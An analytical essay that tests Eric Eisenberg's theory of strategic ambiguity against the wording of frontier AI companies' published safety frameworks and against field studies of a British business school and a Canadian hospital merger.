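# Strategic ambiguity in organizational communication, and how well it explains the drafting of frontier AI safety policies

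## What strategic ambiguity is, and what AI safety frameworks are

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a message open to several interpretations to serve the communicator's goals. A university president uses it by promising "excellence" to professors, donors and students, knowing that each group will understand the word differently. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg brought the term into the study of organizations in 1984. He argued, against the usual advice to be clear, that ambiguous messages hold diverse groups together, ease change and protect people in privileged positions.

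Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do if those models become dangerous. Outside assessors complain that the commitments are vague. It is harder to determine whether that vagueness is strategic ambiguity, which requires distinguishing between several similar terms.

### Strategic ambiguity and the things people confuse with it

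Organization scholars use "ambiguity" loosely. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, define it broadly as either a lack of clarity about something or the presence of multiple, even conflicting, interpretations of it. Those are different conditions, and only the second is ambiguity in the sense that matters here. An invented sentence from a safety policy helps to show why:

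> We will pause deployment of any model with severe cyber capabilities until appropriate safeguards are in place.

("Deployment" means making a model available to users, and "cyber capabilities" means skill at breaking into computer systems.)

Ambiguity is strategic when drafters notice it and keep the wording because it satisfies readers who interpret it differently. For example, "pause deployment" can mean at least two things. The company might only hold back the launch of a new model, or it might also withdraw a model that customers already use. A safety researcher on the staff could believe the company has promised both, while a large customer signs a contract relying on the narrower meaning. If nobody noticed the two meanings during drafting, the ambiguity is ordinary.

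**Vagueness.** The trouble with "severe" is its unclear boundary. A model that can shut down a national power grid is over the line and one that can guess a weak password is not, but many cases in between are hard to place. Two readers can agree completely about what the word means and still not know what to do with a model in that middle stretch. (In practice vagueness often leads to ambiguity, since readers with different interests will draw the line in different places.)

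**Uncertainty.** Perhaps the drafters wrote "severe" because they don't know which test result would show that a model can do great damage. Drawing on the organization theorists James March and Karl Weick, Cappellaro and colleagues tie uncertainty to missing information, which people can partly overcome by collecting more facts. Facts don't resolve ambiguity in the same way, because people lack a shared interpretation. Better hacking tests would reduce the uncertainty behind "severe", but the company has to say whether "pause" covers a model already on sale, because no test can show that. Still, Cappellaro and colleagues treat uncertainty as a precursor of ambiguity, and people who lack facts may write vaguely as a result.

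The company could instead choose secrecy, either by dropping the sentence altogether or by keeping an exact cut-off for "severe" in an unpublished internal document. Eisenberg, writing with a co-author in 1987, treated secrecy and ambiguity as closely related, but readers experience them quite differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published reports on the risks of its models with some details redacted. Because the company states this in advance, readers know that something is missing, whereas readers of an ambiguous sentence may think that nothing has been left out.

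**Open discretion.** Suppose the sentence read "We will decide case by case whether to pause." It would promise almost nothing, but everyone would understand it the same way. Anthropic (2026) did something similar in an April 2026 revision, clarifying that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even where its policy does not require a pause.

Real frameworks often fall somewhere between open discretion and ambiguity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. These phrases leave the decision to the developer. An attentive lawyer recognizes this, but a hurried reader sees the word "pause" and assumes the developer has promised to do it. The same phrase can therefore be open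 discretion to one reader and ambiguous across the whole readership.

Eisenberg insisted that strategic ambiguity arises between a source, a message and a receiver, and is not an attribute of messages. Detailed language can produce it as easily as loose language can. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic described one danger point as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. The phrase looks exact because it has dates and a ratio, but it could mean that AI's capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The second doesn't imply the first, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the progress. Readers asked for clearer language, and about five weeks later Anthropic announced that it meant the first.

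The quick correction suggests that the ambiguity was accidental, since a company that benefited from both readings would have had some reason to keep the wording. However, Cappellaro and colleagues note that Eisenberg never ruled out the possibility that people create ambiguity inadvertently and then use it to reach their goals. An explanation of any loose phrase should therefore cover why it was kept as well as why it was written.

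Some scholars define strategic ambiguity more narrowly. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), for instance, limit it to ambiguity in the communication of goals. That definition is too narrow for safety frameworks. Hardly anyone disputes the goal of avoiding catastrophe, and the parts open to different readings are mostly the procedures: what triggers a response, how strong the response must be and who decides.

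### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Companies call these documents by different names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The research organization METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

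By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The count of twelve is a year old and may now be low, because California has since made publication compulsory for large developers. It also excludes a model framework for the Chinese industry that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes that framework.

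The core of a typical framework is a chain of if-then rules. The developer starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then uses the threat model to set a threshold, a level of model capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It runs evaluations to test whether a model has come near the threshold. If one has, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer is supposed to stop.

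OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates this chain. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, the duty begins earlier, during development. The if-then structure is fairly firm, but what it requires depends heavily on how "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are interpreted.

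Applying a threshold also takes judgment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, based on tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra has them. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

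The frameworks also cover governance of the if-then rules, meaning who decides, who checks and how outsiders find out. Anthropic, for instance, has a channel for employees to report possible breaches of its policy, and a trust that oversees the company can request outside review of its risk reports. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

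Developers revise these texts often, so claims about them depend on the version. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI still uses Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

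AI safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but the law now requires some developers to have one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face fines. In the European Union, companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories commit to writing a framework with measurable risk tiers.

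Some companies have responded by writing more than one document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company that can write one document for regulators and another for everyone else has less need for ambiguous wording that satisfies both, although anyone can compare the two.

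### Who reads a framework

An audience here is a group that reads a statement with its own interests. Stelling and colleagues list several that could use a careful assessment of frameworks: regulators checking legal compliance, investors gauging their exposure to risk, businesses that build on a model and may inherit its liabilities, and civil society groups looking for campaign material.

Employees and rivals also belong on the list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors became much more interested in the practice once candidates gave them this reason. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it shows that at least one company's leader thinks of safety practices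 as signals to several groups at once.

The table lists what each audience plausibly wants and how it might read the invented sentence about pausing deployment. The readings are only illustrations.

| Audience | What it wants from a framework | A likely reading of the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Duties they can check | A duty to pause, though with no test for when it applies |
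| Investors | Assurance that neither a disaster nor a long halt will destroy value | A short delay, on the company's own terms |
| Business customers | Reliable access and no inherited liability | New launches may slip, but current service continues |
| Employees and job candidates | Evidence that the company means what it says about safety | A promise to stop, even at a cost |
| Rival developers | A sense of what the company will really give up, and a model to copy or undercut | A pause that may give them time to catch up |
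| Safety researchers | Thresholds and tests precise enough to criticize | An unfinished rule that lacks a definition of "severe" |
| Civil society groups and journalists | A standard to hold the company to in public | A pledge to quote back later |

Several of these wishes conflict. An investor who reads a sentence as "a short delay" and an employee who reads it as "even at a cost" cannot both be right, and more exact wording would disappoint one of them. Strategic ambiguity ought to be tempting in this kind of situation.

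### Why vague wording may not be strategic

Having a motive for vague wording does not show that a company used it strategically, since vagueness has other possible sources. The main rival explanation is honest uncertainty, in which the writers do not yet know what a precise rule should say. Developers offer this explanation themselves. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail, in advance, on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as giving "important flexibility" while understanding of the field is still young. Both an honestly uncertain company and a strategic one would write such statements, so they do not show which explanation is right.

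Four companies could publish the invented sentence word for word, each for a different reason. At the first, the drafters spend weeks looking for a number to replace "severe" and find no basis for choosing one. At the second, the testing team has a good number, but an executive removes it because investors would ask what happens when a model passes it. At the third, a lawyer deletes the number for fear of lawsuits. At the fourth, two teams that disagree about pausing settle on wording both can accept.

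Only the executive's deletion is plainly strategic ambiguity. The two teams are harder to classify, because Eisenberg's theory also describes people who agree on an abstract statement while keeping different views of what it requires, which he called "unified diversity". Is the vagueness of real safety frameworks what his theory predicts, or do honest uncertainty, legal caution and compromise among drafters explain it just as well? The published sentence is identical in all four companies, so the wording alone can't answer this. An answer requires evidence of what the drafters knew, which readings they foresaw, and what they did once readers told them that a phrase was unclear.

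## Eisenberg's theory and what it predicts

A theory of strategic ambiguity has to predict something besides vague wording, because a calculating executive, a nervous lawyer, a divided committee and a team that doesn't know the answer could all write the same vague sentence. Eisenberg wrote about organizations in general and didn't list tests for a case like AI safety policies, so readers have to derive predictions from his argument, parts of which are imprecise.

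### Why clarity is not the measure

Eisenberg disputed the familiar advice to say exactly what you mean. Gulbrandsen (2019), in *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication*, describes Eisenberg's target as an "optimal model" of communication, which equates strategy with clarity. Eisenberg objected that communicators have "multiple, often conflicting goals" and try to do well enough on all of them instead of as well as possible on one.

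The Uncertainty Project's blog post *What is the right amount of 'Strategic Ambiguity'?* (2023) quotes Eisenberg on what the typical member of an organization has to balance: "being understood, not offending others, and maintaining one's self-image". A manager who thinks a colleague's project is failing could say so clearly with "your project is failing". "I wonder where this is heading" is less clear, but it gives less offence, and the manager won't look foolish if the project recovers.

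Eisenberg concluded that clarity is neither the norm in organizations nor a sensible standard for judging their effectiveness. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since people might usually be unclear and be worse off for it. The second claim depends on the premise about conflicting goals, and on whose goals count. The manager's vague remark may be effective for the manager, while the colleague would rather have known in time to fix the project.

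### Ambiguity lies between people

Eisenberg also rejected the idea that words carry a meaning from one head to another. Goodall, Trethewey and McDonald (2006), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Communication, and Public Diplomacy in an Uncertain World*, trace this idea to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's engineering study of telephones in the late 1940s. In this one-way model, the sender puts the meaning into the words, the receiver takes it out, and repeating the message overcomes any interference. Goodall and colleagues object that receivers actively fit a message into what they already know and judge it partly by how much they trust the source.

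By Eisenberg's definition, as Cappellaro and colleagues quote it, a source has been clear to the degree that it has narrowed the possible interpretations and that the receiver's interpretation matches what the source intended. An assistant of ten years will understand "Handle it the usual way", but a temporary one won't. A forty-page expenses policy can list exact sums and still leave staff disagreeing about whether it covers a taxi home.

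This makes it hard to measure ambiguity by counting vague words. A safety framework could list a dozen tests with an exact score for each, yet leave readers unsure whether one bad score is enough to stop a launch. The definition also assumes that the source meant one thing. When many people have drafted a text, there may be no single intention for a reader's interpretation to match, which is one reason compromise among drafters is hard to separate from strategy.

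### The three functions

The Uncertainty Project quotes the question Eisenberg was trying to answer, which is how an organization can hold together and coordinate its members while leaving them enough freedom to be creative and adapt. His answer is that ambiguity serves three functions.

Suppose a hospital board announces that it will "put patients first". The nurses take this as support for more staff on the wards, the finance director for shorter stays, and the surgeons for better equipment. They would fight over a budget, but they can all endorse the announcement. This is unified diversity, which the board achieves by stating its goal at what Eisenberg called a "level of abstraction at which agreement can occur".

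Listeners interpret the abstract phrase in terms of their own aims, so the speaker seems to share those aims. Eisenberg expected this sense of affinity to make listeners more willing to cooperate. Smith, a communication scholar who studied brewers' "drink responsibly" advertisements, describes strategically ambiguous messages as designed to be interpreted differently by different people, and in more than one way by the same person.

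Goodall and colleagues argue that strategic ambiguity aims at "organized action", which doesn't require shared meaning. The nurses and the finance director might both back a new procedure for discharging patients, each for their own reasons, even if a sceptic would say they haven't really agreed on anything. This works only as long as their actions are compatible. Power also affects interpretation. In a workplace described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, employees took ambiguous messages to mean whatever their managers told them, so there was unity without much diversity.

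The second function of strategic ambiguity is to make change easier over time. A library whose mission is "access to knowledge" can move from books to databases and then to lending laptops without announcing a new mission. The staff keep a sense of continuity while the goals change. Leaders can reinterpret such a text, changing what it is taken to require without rewriting it. Cappellaro and colleagues note that Eisenberg drew some of his examples from political science and international relations, and that later scholars compared managers with candidates who stay vague about their goals to win elections.

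Eisenberg argued that ambiguity's third function is to amplify what people already think of a source and preserve privileged positions. An ambiguous message gives readers less to go on, so they rely more on their opinion of the sender. A respected director who writes "we are looking into it" gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas a precise statement might have reduced people's respect for the director. If ambiguity does amplify existing opinions, a distrusted source that writes the same words should attract more suspicion, and ambiguity should be a poor tool for a company that has already lost its readers' trust.

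Deniability also protects the privileged. Someone who has spoken ambiguously can disown a reading without having said anything plainly false. Eisenberg's examples include a partner who withdraws from a joint project without losing face, and an organization that wants to keep a temporary lead over competitors. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a form of power over receivers in which the source leaves all the interpretation to them and then dismisses any interpretation that threatens it. This is in tension with unified diversity, because the board that lets nurses read "patients first" as they like can later tell them they misread it.

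### Openness, secrecy and later research

Three years after the first article, which was about clarity, Eisenberg wrote about openness with a co-author, Witten. According to Cappellaro and colleagues, the two argued that telling everyone everything can harm an organization, for instance in a crisis or in wage bargaining. A union that reveals the lowest raise it would accept will probably get no more than that. Eisenberg and Witten also argued that disclosure doesn't remove inequalities of power between organizations, or between managers and subordinates.

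That second argument matters for AI companies. If a developer published an exact test score at which it would stop, the precise wording would make a broken promise easier to recognize, but outsiders would still depend on the developer to run the test and report the score.

Researchers after Eisenberg studied series of texts, not just single messages. In the studies that Cappellaro and colleagues group under "conceptual ambiguity", a keyword such as "sustainability" gains several meanings as authors reuse it across documents, and authors also create ambiguity by adding or deleting details between drafts. Safety frameworks suit this approach because developers publish them in successive versions. Eisenberg became more hopeful about ambiguity. According to Evans's review, *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, his collected essays present ambiguous communication as a force for individual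 and social transformation.

### The 2025 review and its four aims

Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic ambiguity*, made the most systematic attempt to work out when ambiguity succeeds. They searched six databases for articles from 1984 to November 2024 and kept 22 empirical studies from highly ranked journals in business and economics. They coded each study for the organization's goal, how it used ambiguity, what helped or hurt, and the outcome.

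They sort the results by whether leaders tightly control how people interpret the message or let people interpret it themselves, and by whether the organization is shaping its surroundings ahead of time or reacting to trouble. Combining these two dimensions gives four aims. The table lists the main devices and conditions for each.

| Aim | How organizations use ambiguity | Said to help | Said to hurt |
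|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and engagement (others interpret, ahead of time) | Broad words that each group fills in | Diverse stakeholders, inclusive leaders, an early stage | Close oversight, unequal power, high uncertainty, prolonged use |
| Flexibility and adaptability (leaders control, ahead of time) | Terms with several meanings, postponed commitments | A culture that tolerates ambiguity, supportive outsiders | Demands for accountability, critical press, leaders who avoid conflict |
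| Control and influence (leaders control, in reaction) | Selective messages, contradictory accounts, silence | Wide managerial discretion, low expectations of transparency | Strict regulation, public awareness, media exposure |
| Reputation and legal protection (others interpret, in reaction) | Vague reassurance, selective disclosure, delay | Weak enforcement, little scrutiny | Strong enforcement, heavy scrutiny, explicit and conflicting demands |

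For all four aims, the review lists short-term gains and long-term drawbacks. Ambiguity used for collaboration brings engagement and a temporary consensus, then mistrust and inconsistent action. When used for legal protection, it brings relief and calmer investors, then damage to the organization's reputation. The review advises managers to start vague and move to explicit guidance in time.

The review lists high uncertainty in the environment among the conditions that hurt collaboration, and few environments are more uncertain than frontier AI. It also finds that a diversity of stakeholders helps a company using ambiguity to protect its reputation, while explicit and conflicting demands hurt it. Companies may therefore be most tempted to be ambiguous where it works worst, since audiences that have spelled out what they want are hard to satisfy with an abstraction. If the review is right,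 ambiguity should also serve AI developers less well now than in 2023, because scrutiny has grown and California now requires compliance with a published framework.

I think most readers of the review would conclude that these conditions are weakly supported, because a plus or minus sign is often based on only one or two case studies and none comes with a measured effect.

 

Selivanovskikh and colleagues acknowledge that their coding was subjective and that the field has no standard way of measuring strategic ambiguity. They also use company reports under Britain's Modern Slavery Act to illustrate ambiguity in "highly regulated contexts" when discussing collaboration, and ambiguity under "weak regulatory enforcement" when discussing legal protection. A law can be demanding on paper and weakly enforced, but then the researchers need to say which of the two matters.

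The selection of studies causes a larger problem. The reviewers kept only articles that treated ambiguity from Eisenberg's perspective, then described the literature as "consistently demonstrating the intentional and proactive deployment of ambiguity". Including only studies of strategic ambiguity guarantees that finding, so the review can't show how often vague wording has a more ordinary cause.

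### Can the theory be wrong?

Eisenberg credits ambiguity with a suspiciously long list of effects. It unites people while letting them differ, and it eases change while protecting those in charge. If readers agree about a text, the ambiguity has unified them, and if they disagree, it has preserved their diversity. The theory counts both results as success, so neither can prove it wrong.

Unified diversity is more testable than that, because a researcher can check its two claims separately by asking readers whether they support a statement and then what it requires in a particular case. The theory predicts broad support but different answers about the case. If readers support the statement and give the same answer, it was clear to them, even if its wording looks vague. If they give different answers and many reject the statement, it is ambiguous but has not united them. If they give the same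 answer but only some support the statement, they disagree about a clear policy.

Communicators have several goals, and almost any outcome will satisfy one of them, so a fair test also has to specify the goal and the audience beforehand. The test needs a date, or at least an event, that ends the short term. Otherwise, a defender of the theory can attribute a rise in trust to the short-term benefits of ambiguity, and a fall to the organization staying vague for too long.

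The wider literature contains evidence against Eisenberg's theory, though some of it is published under other topics. Jarzabkowski and colleagues contrast Eisenberg's line of work with research that treats ambiguity as a lasting obstacle to collective action. In that research, people struggle to agree because they have different and often unstated aims. Eisenberg expected ambiguity to help in very nearly the same situation.

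### Does anyone have to intend it?

Eisenberg's theory allows for drafters who write an ambiguous phrase by accident, notice that it pleases everyone, and keep it. But drafters might also benefit from an ambiguity they never notice. Cappellaro and colleagues cite Giroux's study of the "quality management" movement, in which the term acquired many meanings with little collective intention, and these helped it spread around the world.

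Unnoticed ambiguity shouldn't count as strategy, because an organization can benefit from ambiguity that nobody intended. Selivanovskikh and colleagues seem to agree, since they define strategic ambiguity as a conscious decision and distinguish it from the unintentional kind. However, Giroux's study is among the 22 studies they include.

Researchers can call ambiguity strategic when someone with authority over the text knew that readers interpreted it differently, could have written something clearer, and kept the wording at least partly because the different readings were useful. Under this definition, they don't have to reconstruct what the drafters were thinking when they first wrote the text. Once a critic has publicly pointed out two readings of a phrase, the company can hardly claim not to know about them, so its later behaviour is evidence of whether the ambiguity is strategic.

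### Where the rival explanations overlap with the theory

In principle, honest uncertainty is the rival explanation that is easiest to separate from strategic ambiguity. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity* (Sillince, Jarzabkowski and Shaw, 2012) distinguishes the ambiguity intrinsic to an action from the ambiguity that people construct and exploit. The difficulty of saying when an AI model becomes dangerous is real, but people can still exploit it. The title of a 2023 article on the practice of strategic ambiguity, *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out*, suggests that uncertainty and strategic ambiguity naturally go together. A developer may be unsure where to put a threshold and also glad not to have to choose.

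Legal caution means avoiding statements that someone could enforce or quote in court. Selivanovskikh and colleagues count legal protection among the aims of strategic ambiguity, so on their view legal caution would not be a rival explanation. But the two can be distinguished by what the lawyer wants readers to believe. A lawyer who writes "we may pause at our sole discretion" wants everyone to understand that the company has promised nothing. A lawyer who picks words that employees will read as a promise but a judge won't is using strategic ambiguity for a legal purpose.

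Compromise among drafters overlaps even more with strategic ambiguity. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a hospital merger in which negotiators deliberately removed details from a statement of principle so that people would be comfortable signing it, and they count this as strategic ambiguity. For safety frameworks, it helps to ask whose disagreement shaped the wording. If it was a compromise, the drafters disagreed with one another and gave little thought to outside readers, whereas in the form of Eisenberg's theory that concerns critics of AI companies, they had outside audiences in mind. These explanations can all be true of one document, and conceivably of one sentence.

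### Five predictions for safety frameworks

The table sets five predictions from Eisenberg's theory beside what each rival would lead one to expect.

| Strategic ambiguity | Honest uncertainty | Legal caution | Compromise among drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording is loosest where audiences want incompatible things | Loosest where the science is least settled | Loosest where a promise could bring a lawsuit or fine | Loosest where the drafters disagreed |
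| Each audience thinks the text is on its side | Most readers see an unfinished rule | Careful readers see that the company has kept its freedom | Each internal faction thinks it won, with no clear pattern outside |
| Challenged developers disown readings but keep the text | They admit they don't know, or clarify when they can | They decline to interpret the text, or narrow it in writing | Their staff give conflicting answers |
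| Leaders reinterpret the text and don't rewrite it | They rewrite it as evidence arrives and explain why | They rewrite it before changing what they do | The text stays until one side gains the upper hand |
| The benefit fades when a decision falls due | The gap in knowledge shows, but few readers feel misled | The wording is at its most useful | The drafters' old dispute breaks out again |

Eisenberg's idea of unified diversity predicts loose wording where audiences conflict, since an abstraction is most useful where a precise rule would lose some audience's support. Controversial topics in AI safety are often scientifically uncertain too, so vague wording on them could have either cause. The prediction is easier to test on topics that are controversial or uncertain but not both. Audiences may disagree about whether a "pause" covers a model already on sale or who can overrule the chief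 executive, but a company could settle either question without further research, so immature science can't explain vagueness there. Conversely, testers are unsure how much effort it takes to draw out everything a model can do, but investors and employees are unlikely to disagree about it, so a strategic drafter has little reason to be vague.

**Each audience believes the text favors it.** Readers interpret abstract words in light of their own aims, so employees should find a promise in the text and investors should find flexibility. Because of amplification, this prediction holds only for audiences that already have some trust in the company. Hostile critics should read the same phrase in the worst light. Researchers have to measure trust beforehand, or they could explain away any reader who dislikes the framework as distrustful. Readers must also be able to say what they think the text requires,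 because an investor who approves of a framework without reading it doesn't provide evidence about ambiguity.

**Companies deny a reading but keep the text.** If developers use ambiguity for deniability, we would expect a company to answer a complaint with "we never meant that" and leave the sentence unchanged, so that later readers can misread it the same way. When Anthropic clarified its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one, it instead settled on a single meaning within weeks. This is only one case, and a company may be quicker to clarify a technical ratio than a promise to stop. A refusal to comment is harder to interpret, because a company might refuse for legal reasons or to preserve the ambiguity.

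According to Eisenberg's theory, ambiguous wording lets leaders change course by reinterpreting a policy instead of rewriting it. Developers often revise their safety frameworks, which seems to count against this, but the number of versions is a crude measure. A company could rewrite thirty pages and leave the one disputed phrase untouched, so the versions have to be compared phrase by phrase. Legal requirements complicate the comparison further. Where a company must follow its published framework or pay a fine, its lawyers have a reason to change the text before the company changes its practice, so open revisions after 2025 may reflect the law more than the drafters' honesty.

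Agreement on an abstraction lasts until somebody has to act on it. When a model reaches a threshold, the company either launches it or doesn't, and at least one audience learns that its reading of the policy was wrong. Unified diversity should break down at that point, with resignations, angry critics or nervous investors. Legal caution predicts the opposite, because protective wording becomes useful when a dispute begins. Eisenberg's theory makes both predictions, since it also treats deniability as a benefit of ambiguity, and deniability becomes most useful just as agreement collapses. A careful test would check separately whether employees and safety researchers still trust the company after the decision and whether the company escaped blame for it.

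## Field studies of ambiguity inside organizations

Eisenberg claimed that people can act together on an abstract goal while disagreeing about what it requires. To test this, a researcher has to spend months or years inside an organization, hearing how different groups interpret the same words and watching what they do as a result. Researchers have done this in a business school, a group of hospitals, a cultural organization, a public science funder and a pub. None of these organizations was involved in AI, but in each one several groups had to work with the same ambiguous words, and someone eventually had to act on them.

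### A business school that could not say what "international" meant

The most detailed study is of a British business school, given the pseudonym BizEd. In early 2002 an international agency withheld full accreditation from the school, partly because it saw too little internationalization in the teaching, and said it would reassess the school in 2005. BizEd already had a committee working on an internationalization strategy. For *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) followed that committee for three years. They conducted 34 interviews with its members, observed ten meetings and visited the school every week.

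Nobody seems to have made the goal ambiguous on purpose. One interviewee admitted that "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school". But each group soon settled on a meaning that suited it. Senior academics took internationalization to mean publishing in internationally recognized journals, which they already did, so they saw no need to change anything. Junior academics thought an international school would help their careers but wanted to keep their time for research. Administrators took it to mean exchanges and joint programmes with foreign schools, which would enlarge their own jobs. Senior managers cared about the school's reputation abroad, which accreditation would prove.

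The committee held an awayday in 2003 to settle its mandate. One participant said it produced "no convergence, just greater awareness of different perspectives". The participant added that agreement would have been pointless because the committee needed only common ground, which is close to a definition of unified diversity.

Jarzabkowski and her co-authors then classified each statement in two ways, which gave four rhetorical positions. A statement was "situated" if the speaker pressed the interests of their own group, and "accommodative" if the speaker made room for everyone's. It was also "narrow" if the speaker gave the goal one definite meaning, or "wide" if the speaker acknowledged several.

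| Position | What the speaker does | Example from BizEd | Effect on joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situated-narrow | Gives the goal one meaning that suits the speaker's group, and ignores the rest | Senior academics point out that they already publish abroad | Each group carries on with its own work |
| Situated-wide | Admits that other meanings exist, but treats them as inferior | An administrator complains that three more publications won't improve the school's international credibility | People have grounds to resist |
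| Accommodative-wide | Describes the goal so broadly that everybody's work counts towards it | A senior academic says that what is good for the school is good for the group | Nobody quarrels and nobody is committed to anything |
| Accommodative-narrow | Accepts one definite meaning for the school's sake, for the time being | All the groups call accreditation a priority | People act together |

All four groups used all four positions throughout the three years, sometimes within a single conversation, and their underlying views did not converge.

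They did act together, though. Before the agency's visit in 2005, the dean emailed staff a "hymn sheet" of points to learn, adding that they need not sing in tune as long as they got the words right. Staff rehearsed, and when academics talked too much about their research, a commentator told them to talk about teaching because that was what the agency wanted to hear about. The school won its accreditation. The dean's next email was about a national assessment of research, and the academics could go back to saying that internationalization meant good publications.

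Jarzabkowski and colleagues conclude that collective action is possible without either convergence or commitment. This supports Eisenberg's claim that organized action doesn't need shared meaning, but it matters which of the four positions produced the action. The closest thing at BizEd to Eisenberg's agreement on an abstraction was broad language that everyone could endorse, and it committed nobody to anything. People acted once the goal had a definite meaning, an outside examiner and a date. The researchers argue that ambiguity still helped, because the academics could go along with the managers' definition for a while without giving up their own.

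That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the visit required little effort from the academics, who only had to learn some talking points and turn up. When managers asked for something more demanding, such as teaching abroad, the ambiguity of the goal didn't help them.

### How the ambiguity changed as the deadline approached

The failed teaching exchanges are central to a second article by the same researchers, *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, which draws on the same interviews and meetings. It sorts the speakers into just two groups, managers and academics, and distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity by the speaker's aim.

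In *protective ambiguity*, speakers appeal to common values to guard their own interests. The academics asked whether the school needed accreditation, or said the strategy was too unclear to act on. Managers offered them extra money to teach abroad, but one academic objected to "throwing money at them when we are supposed to be doing research". The managers gave up and turned to student exchanges, which they could organize without the academics.

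*Invitational ambiguity* appeals to common values to draw others in. In 2004 the agency asked whether the school could offer intercultural training to all its students, which it could hardly do without academic staff. Managers presented the training as an extension of research that one group of academics was already doing. A doctoral student in the group had developed such a course. The academics accepted, and the researchers treat their acceptance as the turning point of the process.

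*Adaptive ambiguity* lets speakers take on an audience's values for a limited time, as the academics did during the agency's visit. After three days of interviews, the assessors wrote that they had found a balance of academic and managerial dimensions. Yet the researchers, after three years of observation, reported that the academics had taken few tangible steps in that time apart from the intercultural training. The interviews had given the assessors an impression of common purpose that the longer observation did not support. Anyone who judges a safety framework by talking to a company's chosen representatives has the same problem, since a consistent story may only show that the representatives agreed on what to say.

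The second article also shows that subordinates can use ambiguity against their managers, as the academics at BizEd did quite successfully. Eisenberg had stressed that it protects privileged positions. As a useful side effect, the academics' vague objections to one proposal after another showed the managers which ones they might accept, so the school ended up with student exchanges and a training course that nobody had planned at the start.

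The second article divides the three years into five overlapping phases, with protective ambiguity dominating the early ones and adaptive ambiguity the last. However, the two articles date some of the same remarks differently. "It is not very clear this strategy" is dated 2005 in the first article and June 2003 in the second. An academic's question about "the added value for me" moves from 2005 to March 2004. The researchers changed dates to keep the school anonymous, so the differences may be harmless, but shifting every date by the same amount wouldn't explain them, because the two remarks move by different amounts. The dates matter for the claim that one kind of ambiguity gave way to another, though not for the findings about what each group wanted. The first article also gives a reason to doubt that claim, since it reported that people held the same positions from beginning to end.

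### When the agreement has to become a plan

*Escalating indecision* (Denis, Dompierre and colleagues, 2011) traces the merger mentioned earlier, which a group of large teaching hospitals in Canada attempted between 1995 and 2002. Unlike the participants in BizEd, the hospitals had no deadline after which they could go back to what they were doing before. They had to decide which services each site would provide, and negotiators removed the details of this before the signing.

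Even after the signatures, the hospitals made, unmade and remade the decision for years, with little concrete action, before they took more tangible steps. The researchers call the result a "network of indecision". The participants were attached enough to the common project to keep working on it, but their ideas of what it involved were too different for them to give it a definite form. *Escalating Indecision* attributes this to a combination of strategic ambiguity and "reification", which means treating an abstraction as a real thing. The combination could have trapped people, because the merger became harder to walk away from as it came to seem more real, while the vague wording gave them nothing definite to build.

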